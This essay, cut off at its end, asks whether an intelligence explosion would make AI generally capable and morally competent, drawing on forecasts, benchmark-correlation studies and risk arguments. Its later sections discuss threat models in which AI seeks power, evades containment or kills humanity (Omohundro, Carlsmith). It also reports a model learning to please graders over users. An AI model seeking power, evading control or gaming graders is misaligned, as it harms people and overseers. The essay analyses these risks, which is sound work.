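Better learning methods often help with problems very different from the ones they were invented for. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 to translate languages, and others soon used it for images, speech and protein structure. If automated researchers found a way for models to learn from a tenth as many examples, it would probably help with law and biology as well as code, provided there were examples to learn from.

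That proviso matters because being able to learn a subject isn't the same as being good at it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) criticizes the usual definitions of superintelligence for confusing the two. A gifted student who has never studied medicine might learn it quickly, but she isn't yet competent to perform surgery. Similarly, AI research directly improves the ability to learn, but it improves surgery only once some system has learned surgery.

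AI research may also need fairly broad judgement. Researchers have to choose promising questions, interpret ambiguous results and notice when a project is going wrong. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, discussed his group's newer model in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). In that model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold, because the company would still have the same computing power and the same judgement about which experiments to run. So he thinks a very fast explosion would come mostly from better research judgement.

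Lifland makes a similar point about long tasks. Someone who can carry out a hundred-year project already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and correct them, so a five-hundred-year project would demand few new skills, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may demand many. He admits he has had trouble making this intuition rigorous. It also isn't clear how far such skills would carry over from research to other work. A programmer usually finds out within minutes that the code doesn't run, but a diplomat may not find out for years that a concession was a mistake.

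Companies would also have a strong commercial reason to turn their automated researchers to other subjects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the change to spread in roughly this way. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. According to Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Aschenbrenner pictured data centres full of automated researchers that improve their algorithms until they can solve robotics, drone warfare and everything else. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likewise expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into a decade.

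### What AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives a more detailed timetable. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the rise to superintelligence into four stages:

- a superhuman coder does the coding involved in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies;
- a superhuman AI researcher does the whole of the best human AI researcher's job, again faster and cheaply;
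- a superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than any human;
- an artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Only the last definition covers anything outside AI research. A company could in principle reach the third stage with a system that was hopeless at diplomacy. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to the fourth stage in about a year, during 2027.

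Lifland said that, for each gap, the group estimated how long the company's human researchers would take to get from one stage to the next without the new AI. The group then divided that time by how much the AI would speed up the work. If people needed three years and the AI made research five times as fast, the step would take about seven months. The estimates of the speed-up came partly from surveys, with questions such as how much better the top researchers' judgement is than the typical researcher's. The estimates of how long people would need were rougher. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, supplied some of them, and Lifland extrapolated to the others.

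This method treats the last step, from skill at AI research to skill at everything else, as a matter of doing more AI research. That would be right if a brilliant AI researcher could be turned into a brilliant diplomat by a certain amount of AI research alone. But if the system also needed experience of diplomacy, doing the research five times as fast wouldn't let it gain that experience five times as fast.

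FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) records that the authors' dates have since drifted later, during 2025, and then earlier again at the start of 2026. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, a lower bar than the superhuman coder.

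In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had progressed at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Their forecasts have again become slightly earlier, and assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. They also corrected the model to include the time needed to train new systems, which made very fast explosions less likely.

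In the AXRP interview, Lifland gives a median of two years for the step from automated coder to superintelligence, and about a one in five chance that it takes ten years or more. His median dates for the two were about 2032 and 2036, but the four years between them aren't his median wait, because each forecast has a long tail of late dates. The one-year jump in the scenario is therefore faster than one of its authors now thinks most likely.

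The group also wants to slow AI development. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, so the date is a recommendation rather than a new forecast.

### Reed's argument from practice

Reed thinks that AI is starting to build itself, but he doubts that this would quickly produce a superintelligence good at everything. Other sceptics expect a shortage of computing power or of easy ideas. Reed argues instead that getting good at solving problems requires a source of those problems, and that most of them come only from slow, expensive contact with the real world. He warns that he makes bombastic claims, often flippantly. He would also welcome his conclusion, so he invites readers to discount what he says for wishful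 thinking.

Reed starts from the view that AI seems to get good at whatever it has a chance to practise, instead of drawing on one general intelligence that grows over time. He thinks this explains jaggedness, where a system is superhuman at some tasks but poor at others that people find easier. AI could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when it was far from able to practise law, and it kept losing at tic-tac-toe. Reed sees no reason why this unevenness would end once AI took over AI research.

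Reed finds more evidence in how companies add new skills. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed asks whether people will keep solving week-long problems one at a time until AI reaches superintelligence.

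Reed argues that models lack the data they would need to practise most jobs. The internet has many descriptions of what people do at work and plenty of advice on how to do it, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Coding is the main exception, because the program a programmer sets out to make is itself text, and programmers have put an enormous amount of it on the website GitHub. Reed writes that there is no GitHub for raising money from investors, winning a knife fight or negotiating with the Houthis.

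Reed compares training a model on such descriptions to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude can write well about strategy in the card game Dominion, but it isn't great at the game, because its training taught it to give advice that looks good, whether or not it wins. Reed also guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its current level at coding would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work is in that position now.

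He admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess, but he is fairly confident that no AI company could tell from its data which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. An AI might well help engineers design a better drone, but he doubts it could do the whole job without hearing from soldiers at the front or watching its first prototypes crash.

Reed's first objection to a company simulating the missing experience is that its automated researchers couldn't tell whether the simulation was any good. On SWE-bench, a widely used test in which models fix problems in real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading. The difficulty would be worse outside coding. Suppose a future Claude devises a new algorithm and needs to check whether the algorithm makes the next Claude better at becoming president of the United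 States. It can run a test of becoming president, but a higher score might only mean that the new model is better at the test. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Reed's second objection is more speculative, and he isn't sure he fully understands the economics behind it. Friedrich Hayek argued that markets reveal information about what people want and know that no central planner could collect. If Reed is right to extend this to AI, some of the data doesn't exist until a product goes on sale and people decide whether to buy it. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his moves, and the plan is useless within about five minutes of play. He expects something similar to happen to a "superintelligence" that leaves the data centre after a year of improving itself.

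None of this is meant to show that superintelligence is impossible. Reed thinks the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in fifty years. But he expects general ability to come slowly, from putting AI to work across the economy and learning from the results. An AI company might instead rebuild parts of the economy for itself, say by opening factories and paying the workers to wear cameras, but that would also be slow and expensive.

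### Can better learning make up for missing experience?

One objection to Reed is that future AI will need much less data. Current models learn very inefficiently compared with people, and automated researchers might make them as efficient as people or much more so. Reed doubts that better algorithms have improved data efficiency much so far, because many of the apparent gains seem to have come from better data. He also says that even a huge improvement won't help if there is no relevant data.

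That last point seems hasty. A new diplomat hasn't negotiated with the Houthis either, but she can draw on other negotiations, on history and on a lifetime of dealing with people. The dispute is about how much a model can likewise carry over from other things it has learned.

Reed's evidence on this question is suggestive but not strong. He concedes that he may be underrating reinforcement learning, but if practice at one task helped much with others, he would expect the companies to have shown it by now. Reed says that when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeatedly pressed Amodei for evidence, Amodei offered only weak comparisons with how early language models generalised from ordinary text. Patel thinks the companies' efforts to build in one skill after another suggest that they don't expect their models to generalise well. Still, companies have reasons to keep their training results secret.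 They would also fix particular failures by hand even if training carried over fairly well, because customers want the failures fixed now.

A commenter on Interconnects, replying to a similar essay by another sceptic, however, thinks that many present abilities already come from fairly distant generalisation and expects more of the same. The commenter also suggests rewarding models for research ideas that turn out to improve performance, which would give automated researchers a real test of their ideas, at least in small experiments. This would help them get to the later stages of AI research, but the proposal does little to explain how they would learn to run a restaurant.

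Another answer is that the system needn't know everything before it leaves the data centre. It could learn as it went along, like a clever person in a new job. Reed replies that researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method was best, much as evolution tested brains on many problems.

But they wouldn't need problems from every field. They could train a system on some games, programming languages and branches of mathematics, then test how quickly it learned others they had left out of its training. A method that passed this test might still fail in a restaurant. Reed could fairly object that the problems in a data centre aren't varied enough, but that is a weaker claim than saying each skill needs its own practice in the world.

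Once at work, such a system could also gain experience faster than any person. Drexler uses the example of self-driving cars, where what one car learns can improve how all the others drive. A million copies of an AI, each in a different office, could gather more experience of office work in a week than a person gets in a career. But a ten-year medical trial would still take ten years, however many copies watched it. So the delay Reed predicts might be short for accountancy and long for medicine or politics.

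Reed's essay has attracted few detailed replies. In the most substantive, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy points to "grokking", in which a model that has memorised its examples suddenly starts to handle new ones after much more training. If generalisation can jump like that, a company might not need data from every trade, only enough from industries where AI is easy to introduce, such as online software. The commenter admits that nobody knows how much would be enough. The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, in *Automation's Asymptote*, calls Reed's essay very good but mostly restates it. Reed recorded the essay as a podcast in August 2026 without changing the argument.

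The forecasters have acknowledged part of the problem. The model in the August update assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thinks that treating data separately would probably make his dates a bit later, at least if synthetic data is hard to rely on. Those dates are for when AI will automate coding, which has more data than almost anything else. If data is a concern for coding, it should be a larger one for extending AI's abilities from AI research to everything else.

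I expect Reed is right about a sealed data centre but less right about the world as it is. AI companies already have customers and can keep learning from them while AI models take over the research. Even in *AI 2027*, the systems spread through the company and the government. But they become superintelligent at every cognitive task in 2027, before they build robots on a large scale in 2028. Reed would instead put much of the work in the world before superintelligence.

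Moral reasoning may not fit Reed's pattern. He says that AI does best where the written version of a problem is the whole problem, and people do much of their moral reasoning in writing. A system with no experience outside the data centre might therefore discuss ethics well but be useless at running an election campaign. But his card game example applies here too, since a model trained to produce moral advice that looks good might not give good advice.

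### Many services and no general machine

Drexler describes a third possibility, in which an explosion produces general ability that no single machine has. He thinks of AI systems as services that perform tasks, such as translating a document, designing a chip or developing new services. Specialised tools would each do part of AI research, and the improved tools would do the next round of work faster. Progress could accelerate in this way even if no system rewrote itself or had any aim beyond its own task.

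He calls the end point comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do nearly anything people wanted and quickly develop whatever was missing. A city is general in much the same sense. Its residents include people who can perform brain surgery and people who can repair violins, though perhaps no single resident can do both.

Drexler wrote in 2019 that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over such services. The leading companies now sell single models that translate, write code and answer legal questions, which counts against his view to some extent. He allowed for services with broad knowledge, since a translator does better work if it knows about the world, but he denied that broad knowledge has to come with broad aims. He also thought that services would bring many dangers of their own, including help for malicious people and for anyone who wanted to build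 a dangerous general agent.

If Drexler's picture is even partly right, it is unclear what "the AI" in Adelstein's argument refers to. Adelstein imagines one reasoner that sees why killing everyone would be wrong and changes its goals to match. In a collection of services, one system could have the moral understanding while another has the power. Drexler proposes training models to predict what people would approve or disapprove of. Suppose a company has such a model, along with a separate service that designs viruses for medical research. The model can predict that people would be horrified by a plan to release a virus, but it has no plans of its own to give up, and the service that designs the viruses may not be able to predict that anyone would object.

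The prediction would do some good if engineers had set up the first system to check and block the second one's work. But that would be a safety measure people had designed, not a rational mind acting on what it understands. A general agent could also use the approval model as a politician uses a pollster, to find out what people will object to and how to get around them.

Adelstein could reply that services without goals of their own have no terrible goals for moral understanding to correct. That seems right, but any safety then comes from the absence of such goals, so his argument is needed only for agents with both broad ability and goals of their own.

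### What depends on the definition

The definition of an intelligence explosion guarantees only that AI gets better at improving AI, faster and faster. It guarantees general ability only if, as in Good's version, the first machine must already have it.

Adelstein's first two premises therefore have to use "explosion" in the same sense. On Good's definition, an explosion can start only from a machine that already outdoes people at everything. The second premise is then safe, but the first, that the main dangers are explosions, leaves out every scenario that starts with a specialist in coding, including *AI 2027*. If a specialist can also start an explosion, the first premise covers far more of the scenarios that people now worry about, but the second becomes a forecast.

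The second premise seems fairly plausible as a forecast over several years. Companies want general systems, learning methods often carry over to new subjects, and AI systems used in workplaces can collect much of the experience they lack. It is much less certain that a system would surpass people at nearly everything within months of AI research being automated. The estimates behind that timetable rest on rough guesses about how long human researchers would need, and Reed gives a good reason to think that research time alone wouldn't be enough.

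General ability could rise quickly without bringing every skill at once or putting them all in one agent. A system might be far better at chemistry than any chemist and still be a poor judge of people. Moral understanding is another ability of the kind Chalmers called H, so someone who expects it to come with the explosion has to show that it grows along with skill at AI research.

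## Do the abilities of current AI systems rise together?

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, but companies have released hundreds of language models since 2019, and researchers have given many of them the same tests. If the models that are better at coding also tend to be better at law, science and other subjects, we have some reason to expect other skills to grow along with skill at AI research, as Chalmers's condition requires. An explosion is more likely to produce a machine that is strong in some skills and weak in others if each skill rises separately.

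### How to find a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explained the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI. They treat each model as a person and each benchmark, or standard test, as an exam. Suppose four models get these made-up scores:

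| Model | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

Systems C and D beat A and B at maths, coding and law, but the order within each pair varies. The correlation is 0.8 between maths and coding, 0.8 between maths and law, and 0.6 between coding and law. A correlation of 1 means that the scores move exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

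Principal component analysis finds the weighted average of the tests that explains as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the models' scores differ. It first rescales the tests so that each contributes one unit of variance, for a total of three here. The variance explained by a plain average is the sum of all the correlations, counting each pair of tests twice and each test's correlation of 1 with itself once, divided by the number of tests. That is (3 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6)) / 3 = 2.47 units, or 82% of the total. The best weights lean slightly towards maths, but they also explain about 82%.

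The figure would be 33% for three unrelated tests and 100% for three whose scores rose and fell exactly together. It would be 20% for five unrelated tests, so studies that use different numbers of tests aren't directly comparable. The figure describes how the models in the sample differ from one another, so it depends on which models are included, and it doesn't mean that 82% of what a model can do comes from a general ability.

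### What the studies found

Studies of real models have found figures in the same range. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed about a hundred publicly available models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. One component explained about 80% of the variance, and three together about 97%. Within each family of models, ability also rose predictably with the computing power used in training. Krakauer cites another 2024 study, by Ilić and Gignac, in which one factor explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks.

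The factor looks weaker in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a wider mix of tests, including advanced mathematics, software repair and computer-aided design. The largest component explained about half the variance, and all the main tests had positive, fairly similar weights on it. Many models had taken only some of the tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the pattern look clearer than it is.

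Epoch AI also combines 39 benchmarks into a single index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. Epoch AI finds that a model's score on the index predicts its scores on the individual benchmarks very well.

Epoch AI also ranked models on each of about 15 benchmarks and correlated every pair of rankings. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects, although Epoch AI's write-up swaps the last two figures in one place. A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in maths.

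### One factor needn't mean one ability

Epoch AI describes two kinds of world that could produce these results. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves that ability gets a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unconnected abilities, and companies work on all of them because customers want them all.

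Contingent circumstances could produce a strong general factor. Suppose well-funded schools hire better French teachers and better swimming coaches. Schools whose pupils speak good French will also have good swimmers, even though French lessons don't improve anyone's swimming. Similarly, rich AI companies buy more chips and more training data in every subject, and all the companies train on much the same internet text.

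Time has a similar effect. A model from 2019 is worse than a model from 2025 at nearly everything, whatever the reason. Krakauer tried to remove this effect for 19 models that had all taken the same five tests, in general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, coding and science. He compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The share of variance that one factor explained fell from 90% to 77%, so the factor doesn't only reflect newer models being better. But a model that scores well for its date may simply come from a company that spent more on everything.

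Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest component of its data, which it named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general scores predicted at tasks such as operating a computer, and worse at vision and the hardest maths. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this apparently didn't make its models exceptionally good at maths. However, the component was only borderline statistically significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

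Krakauer argues that the general factor has started to break up. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before they answer. The later group contains four models, far too few to establish a trend.

He also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation, but the subtraction alone would produce a similar result. Once you subtract a model's overall level, any scores above that level must be balanced by scores below it. With five tests that count about equally, the remaining correlations should average about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The positive correlations that remain between competition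 maths and advanced science, and between school maths and coding, are more informative.

A more telling test would use tasks unlike any the models had practised. Epoch AI suggests this, but warns that outsiders don't know what the companies used in training. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, comes fairly close to such a test. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. With software that let it keep its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

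This is the best evidence here for a general skill at learning new things. It is hard to explain if models can do only what they have practised in nearly the same form. However, OpenAI might have trained the model on similar games. The games also give quick feedback, which a new diplomat or manager rarely gets.

### How far apart the fields are

Correlations show whether models improve in different fields together, but a field can improve along with the others and still be years behind. METR's time horizon gives a common unit for measuring that gap. It is the time a human needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts.

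METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, science questions and maths contests, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involved navigating web pages or operating a computer by looking at its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

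A fiftyfold gap is only between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was a little under two years behind software. If both keep growing at the same rate, the lag will stay the same. The figure for self-driving, however, takes 20 months to double. In that time, a field that doubles every four months grows 32-fold, so the gap between them widens 16-fold.

These estimates are rough, partly because METR had to guess how long people would take on many of the tasks. The researchers who built one of the computer-use tests also found that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, so better tools might close some of the gap without any improvement in reasoning. But models did about as badly on the web test, where they could read the structure of the page as text. METR gave no horizon for questions about videos, because longer videos weren't much harder for the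 models.

Even the software figure is uncertain. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still predicts that horizons will differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The benchmarks in METR's comparison test hardly any of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States.

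### Famous theorems and coffee mugs

Mathematics shows how quickly one ability can rise. Alberto Romero writes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that at the end of 2025, AI was better at maths than students but worse than professors. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt still put AI's ability at about the level of a contest problem. By May, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane.

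On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers containing more than 372 full or partial proofs, about 300 of them formally verified, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). The papers included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average of three hours of computing allotted per question, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in the field. Other people quickly confirmed that the proof passed a computer check, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*

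In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and four close variants of each question. The weakest models did far worse on this stricter measure.

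Chance errors would explain some of that drop. A model with a 3% chance of a mistake on each question would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. But the mistakes were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of them. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

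Kelly and colleagues chose their questions partly because at least one of five models had got them wrong in May or June 2026. So the exam shows that strange failures remain, but not how common they are among easy questions in general. The failures also seem to be getting rarer, since Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. The weak spots have been improving too, even if they started surprisingly weak for a machine that can do advanced mathematics.

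Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing, a skill that matters directly to an intelligence explosion. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and rescore the proposals. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had clear and confident preferences, then asked models to pick the better proposal in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the strongest models on other tests, did little better than chance.

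The test had only 92 pairs, so a model's score could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, and even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also measures agreement with safety researchers' preferences, and a model could disagree with them and be right about which projects would succeed. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that addressed different questions, which suggests that some of the difficulty came from how the test presented the proposals. Still, if good judgement about research rose closely with general ability, the strongest models would probably have done better.

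### Why checkable answers matter

The leading explanation is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, because reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can check a proof automatically, and a test program can do much the same for code, so a model can practise millions of times at little cost. Nobody can check a proposal for safety research this way. In the *TASTE* study, the researchers' preferences matched only about 53% of the time before discussion, and testing a proposal by carrying it out might take months.

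Checking also helps after training. A system can attempt a proof a thousand times and keep one that the proof checker Lean accepts. But if it writes a thousand research proposals, it has to judge for itself which is best. This may be why models choose experiments well in *TasteVal*, where they see each experiment's result before choosing the next, but do badly in *TASTE*, where they see no results.

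Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They note that most tests of whether AI could improve itself use easily verified tasks. Their main evidence on open-ended tasks is the two AI-written research papers that the original researchers rejected. Those papers show that a gap exists, but to show that it is growing, researchers would have to repeat such experiments with newer models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

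The explanation fits the difference between mathematics and the experimental sciences. Defector points out that physicists need experiments to decide between theories that all make mathematical sense. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) trying to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity, but didn't get one.

Having a clear answer can't be the whole explanation, though. Anyone can count the coffee mugs without steam in an image, and a company could produce endless practice questions like this, yet models still get them wrong. The cause may be how models process images, or companies may not have put much effort into such questions. Self-driving software also gets feedback, but gathering it on real roads is slow, and mistakes can kill people. Quick, safe practice seems to matter at least as much as a clear answer, which fits Reed's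 argument that AI gets good at what it can practise.

Companies can also make open-ended work partly checkable. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains in law, office work and science from a single new model. In the legal test, the model has to write a document that meets every requirement of a detailed brief, and a grader can check each one. OpenAI chose which results to publish, but simultaneous gains in such different kinds of work are evidence that abilities rise together.

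The danger is that the model learns to satisfy the grader instead of the client. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He sums this up as very high intelligence and very low wisdom. This is one reviewer's opinion, supported by other users' complaints, but it fits what one would expect from training on whatever graders can measure.

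The same problem affects the studies of general factors. Nearly all their benchmarks have answer keys, because researchers need an easy way to score dozens of models. A factor that explains 75% of the variance in those tests shows that checkable abilities have risen together, but it is much weaker evidence about whether judgement rises with them. *AGC-Bench* (2026) goes beyond answer keys by testing creativity, and one factor explained 81.5% of the variance across 83 models and six creative domains. The factor remained after a statistical correction for reasoning ability. But the correction relied on one kind of letter puzzle, and a general factor in creativity could still come from companies spending more on everything.

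### What this predicts for an explosion

There is fairly strong evidence that the abilities of AI systems have risen together over the past few years. Models that were better at one kind of task were usually better at the others, and even the odd failures on easy questions are becoming less frequent. There is much weaker evidence that improving one ability improves the rest, because companies were working on many abilities at once.

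In the deep world, an intelligence explosion would raise nearly every ability, because automated researchers would only have to improve the one ability behind them. Weak areas would still start behind, but they could catch up quickly. If AI made research ten times as fast, and catching up depended only on research, a two-year lag would shrink to about ten weeks.

In the contingent world, automated researchers would have to improve each ability separately. They might, since there would be many of them and their employer would want a product that could do everything. But they would need training data and a way to measure success for each ability, and adding researchers wouldn't always provide those. Skill in mathematics and software could improve quickly while skill in management, nursing or research judgement barely changed.

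In AI research, a computer can check whether new code trains a model faster, but it can't easily check whether a line of research is worth a year's effort. If the checkable work is enough to keep progress accelerating, an explosion could produce systems with superhuman technical skill and mediocre judgement. If it isn't, progress would slow until the systems' research judgement improved, and any explosion that followed would come from systems with better judgement than today's.

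The second possibility is only somewhat less damaging to Adelstein's argument. A system could learn which experiments are promising by running millions of them, but it would have no comparable way to check its answers to moral questions. We therefore need separate evidence of how well models handle those questions.

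## Does dangerous AI have to arrive through a fast, general jump?

Adelstein's first premise is that the main scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous are intelligence explosions. He needs the danger to come from a fast, general jump, in which AI rises far above human ability in nearly all cognitive domains within months or a few years, because he expects that kind of system to reason well about ethics. But if abilities can rise unevenly, a system might become dangerous while still good at only a few things. People might also lose control gradually, without any one system making a jump.

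### Why a jump would be so dangerous

Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo play Go far better than any person, and nobody is afraid of them. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this is because such a program can't leave its frame, the range of things it treats as relevant. A chess program evaluates moves on a board of 64 squares. Its opponent's mood and the building's electricity supply are outside its frame, so making it better at chess would never lead it to interfere with either.

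Müller and Cannon contrast this with a chess computer imagined by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The computer works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and it might conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to get them. Müller and Cannon point out that it becomes dangerous only by reasoning about things other than chess. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that threatened humanity would need some of the general's ability to reconsider the problem.

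A system that is weak outside one domain is also easier to contain. If it is brilliant at chemistry but can't write code or persuade anyone, engineers can keep it off the internet and check its suggestions before anyone acts on them. Those precautions might fail against a system that is better than the engineers at everything, including persuasion.

The other reason to fear a jump is that gradual change gives developers time to learn from early failures and governments time to pass laws. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would make other risks worse. One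 said, "It just speeds up other threat models." That is a good reason to fear an explosion, but it also implies that the other threats exist without one.

Forecasts suggest something similar. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity over a five-year period. If AI could match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100. If AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median was 2%. Intelligence explosions may not explain the whole difference, since AI might reach the higher level by 2030 without one. Some of the 2% might also come from an explosion after 2030.

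Slow progress in AI could still be dangerous if progress in controlling it were even slower, because extra time helps only if people use it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) compare what AI can do with people's capacity to monitor, restrain and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever AI's abilities grow faster than that capacity, even if both grow slowly. The paper has no common unit for the two, so nobody can calculate the gap, and a widening gap might still be safe if the safeguards had a large margin to begin with.

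Progress can also be gradual inside a company and look sudden to everyone else. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer thought companies would not release models that can do AI research. If so, governments would have less time to respond than the pace of the research suggests.

### A few dangerous abilities

An AI might be able to overpower people even if it were better than them in just some strategically important domains, as the philosopher Leonard Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He cites Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which sets out the best-known argument of this kind.

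Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power. He argues that people may well learn to build such systems by 2070 and will have strong incentives to use them, but may find it much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways. Some of those systems might then take enough power to leave humanity permanently without any. In 2021 he put the chance of all this by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

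Carlsmith's argument has no premise about speed. A system that took thirty years to develop could meet all his conditions, although slower progress would give people more chances to notice trouble. The argument does require some breadth, because a system that plans to gain power has to know about much more than its own specialty. Müller and Cannon's point about frames therefore rules out AlphaGo but not the systems Carlsmith describes. Müller and Cannon concede that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage without being a general superintelligence.

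Such a system could also make up for some of its weaknesses. One that was very good at hacking but bad at persuasion could steal money and pay for help from people or from specialised AI services of the kind Drexler describes. It would still need enough judgement to choose the right help and avoid getting caught, but that is a lot less than being superhuman at everything.

### Losing control slowly

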